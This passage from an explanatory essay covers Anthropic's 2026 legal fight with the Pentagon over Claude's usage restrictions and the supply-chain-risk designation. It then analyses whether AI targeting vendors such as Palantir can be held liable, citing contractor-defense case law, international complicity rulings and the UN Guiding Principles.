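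Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that a promise to obey the law would not cover everything AI makes possible, because existing law was not written to address some of it.

The Pentagon answered that it should decide how to use a product within the law. It also distrusted Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company could alter Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

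On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, one day before the first strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, and the Pentagon then ordered its products removed within 180 days.

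Hegseth relied on two statutes, and a different court reviewed his use of each:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Statute | Section 3252, on defense procurement | The broader supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition of a risk? | No | Yes, and its motives don't matter |
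| Why did the Pentagon act? | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the lack of advance notice unlawful? | Yes | Any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The rulings are partly compatible, because the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. They conflict more directly on the Pentagon's reasons. The California judge pointed out that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and had told it "we are very close here", which would be odd if they suspected it of sabotage. The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

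The majority had signaled its concern at the hearing in May, when Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering deceptive, subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

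On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic therefore entered December with one designation set aside and the other in force.

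The dispute has less to do with target nomination than the publicity suggests. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions covered strikes that an officer approves, so they would not have stopped the attack on the school in Minab even if Claude had been involved. Anthropic and Palantir both leave decisions about such strikes to the military.

The wider demand for "any lawful use" clauses affects the argument about responsibility, because a vendor that signs one can truthfully tell the public that its contract gives it no right to object to a lawful strike. But the vendor gave up that right to win the business, and it still has a duty to build the product carefully and to warn about known faults.

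### Can victims sue a vendor?

Palantir printed on every page of its Target Workbench brochure that the content "shall not create a warranty of any kind" and that results may vary. Under American sales law, a specific factual claim in a brochure can become an enforceable promise to the buyer, and the notice is there to prevent that. The notice covers the brochure, but the software may still have warranties in a signed contract that the public can't see. The notice concerns promises to customers, so a family whose house was destroyed by a rocket would have to sue for negligence or a defective product.

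American law makes that very difficult. In 1988, in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, the Supreme Court considered the death of a Marine helicopter copilot who drowned after a crash, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outward against the water. The Court held that a supplier of military equipment isn't liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
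- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

The government contractor defense is easier to apply to a mechanical part, such as a hatch, than to a machine-learning model. The Pentagon can specify that a detector must find launchers, but nobody specifies how it will react to something like a wet grain auger at dusk. If the vendor chose a default ranking and the Pentagon never examined it, the vendor would struggle to show that the government approved it. The defense also requires vendors to warn the government about dangers they know of, which gives them a good reason to disclose known failures, at least to the customer.

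A vendor may have a second defense that doesn't depend on specifications. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' families sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that in combat neither the government nor its suppliers owed a duty of reasonable care to people the military directed force against, even by mistake. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran. The 1992 ruling would probably also be an obstacle for relatives of the children killed at Minab if they sued a software company in an American court.

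Courts have been more divided over whether these defenses protect contractors that broke the military's instructions. The government can still sue a vendor that lied about test results to win a contract, and neither defense binds a foreign court or protects anyone from criminal charges.

### Complicity in crimes

The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies, so a prosecutor there would have to charge an executive or an engineer. Some national courts can also try companies. Courts have convicted suppliers over crimes that customers committed with their products. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death for supplying the pesticide Zyklon B to the SS when they knew the SS used it to murder people. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes because he had sold chemicals for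 poison gas to Saddam Hussein's government.

To convict someone of aiding a crime, international tribunals have generally required that he knew he was assisting it and that his help had a substantial effect. The International Criminal Court's statute also requires that he acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, though lawyers disagree about how much that adds. A developer whose detector mislabels a school as a barracks meets none of these tests. If the officer who approved the strike made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for anyone to be complicit in.

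A vendor faces greater risk if it keeps adapting and supplying a system after credible evidence emerges that an army uses it to commit crimes. Palantir denied any involvement with Lavender in a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It said it was proud to support other Israeli defense work and that it applies human rights due diligence to that work.

### The UN Guiding Principles

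The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They aren't binding, but Palantir cites them, so they are a reasonable standard for judging the company. Under them, a company should respect human rights whether or not its government does. They distinguish between causing harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a product or a customer. A company that causes or contributes to harm should help remedy it, while one that is only linked to harm should still use whatever influence it has to prevent or reduce it.

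By Mosley's account of Maven, Palantir belongs at most in the last group. That is plausible when a headquarters misuses a well-designed product after clear warnings. A vendor looks more like a contributor if its default steered officers toward the more harmful weapon, or if it knew about a fault and didn't fix it. The UN human rights office also holds that a company can go from being linked to a harm to contributing to it if it learns of the harm and doesn't take reasonable steps to address it.

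Palantir's letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation quoted the Principles on the "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality" to explain why the company couldn't be more specific. The phrase comes from Principle 21, which also asks companies to publish enough information for others to evaluate how they responded to a particular harm. For Maven, that could mean publishing what Palantir changed after Minab and why, without identifying any target.

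A vendor could also use its influence before anything goes wrong, by asking for a contract clause that requires an independent audit after grave civilian harm. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires such an audit, along with a pause and a public accounting. A vendor could seek the clause even under the Pentagon's current terms because, unlike a ban on autonomous weapons, it would still let the military use the software for any lawful purpose.
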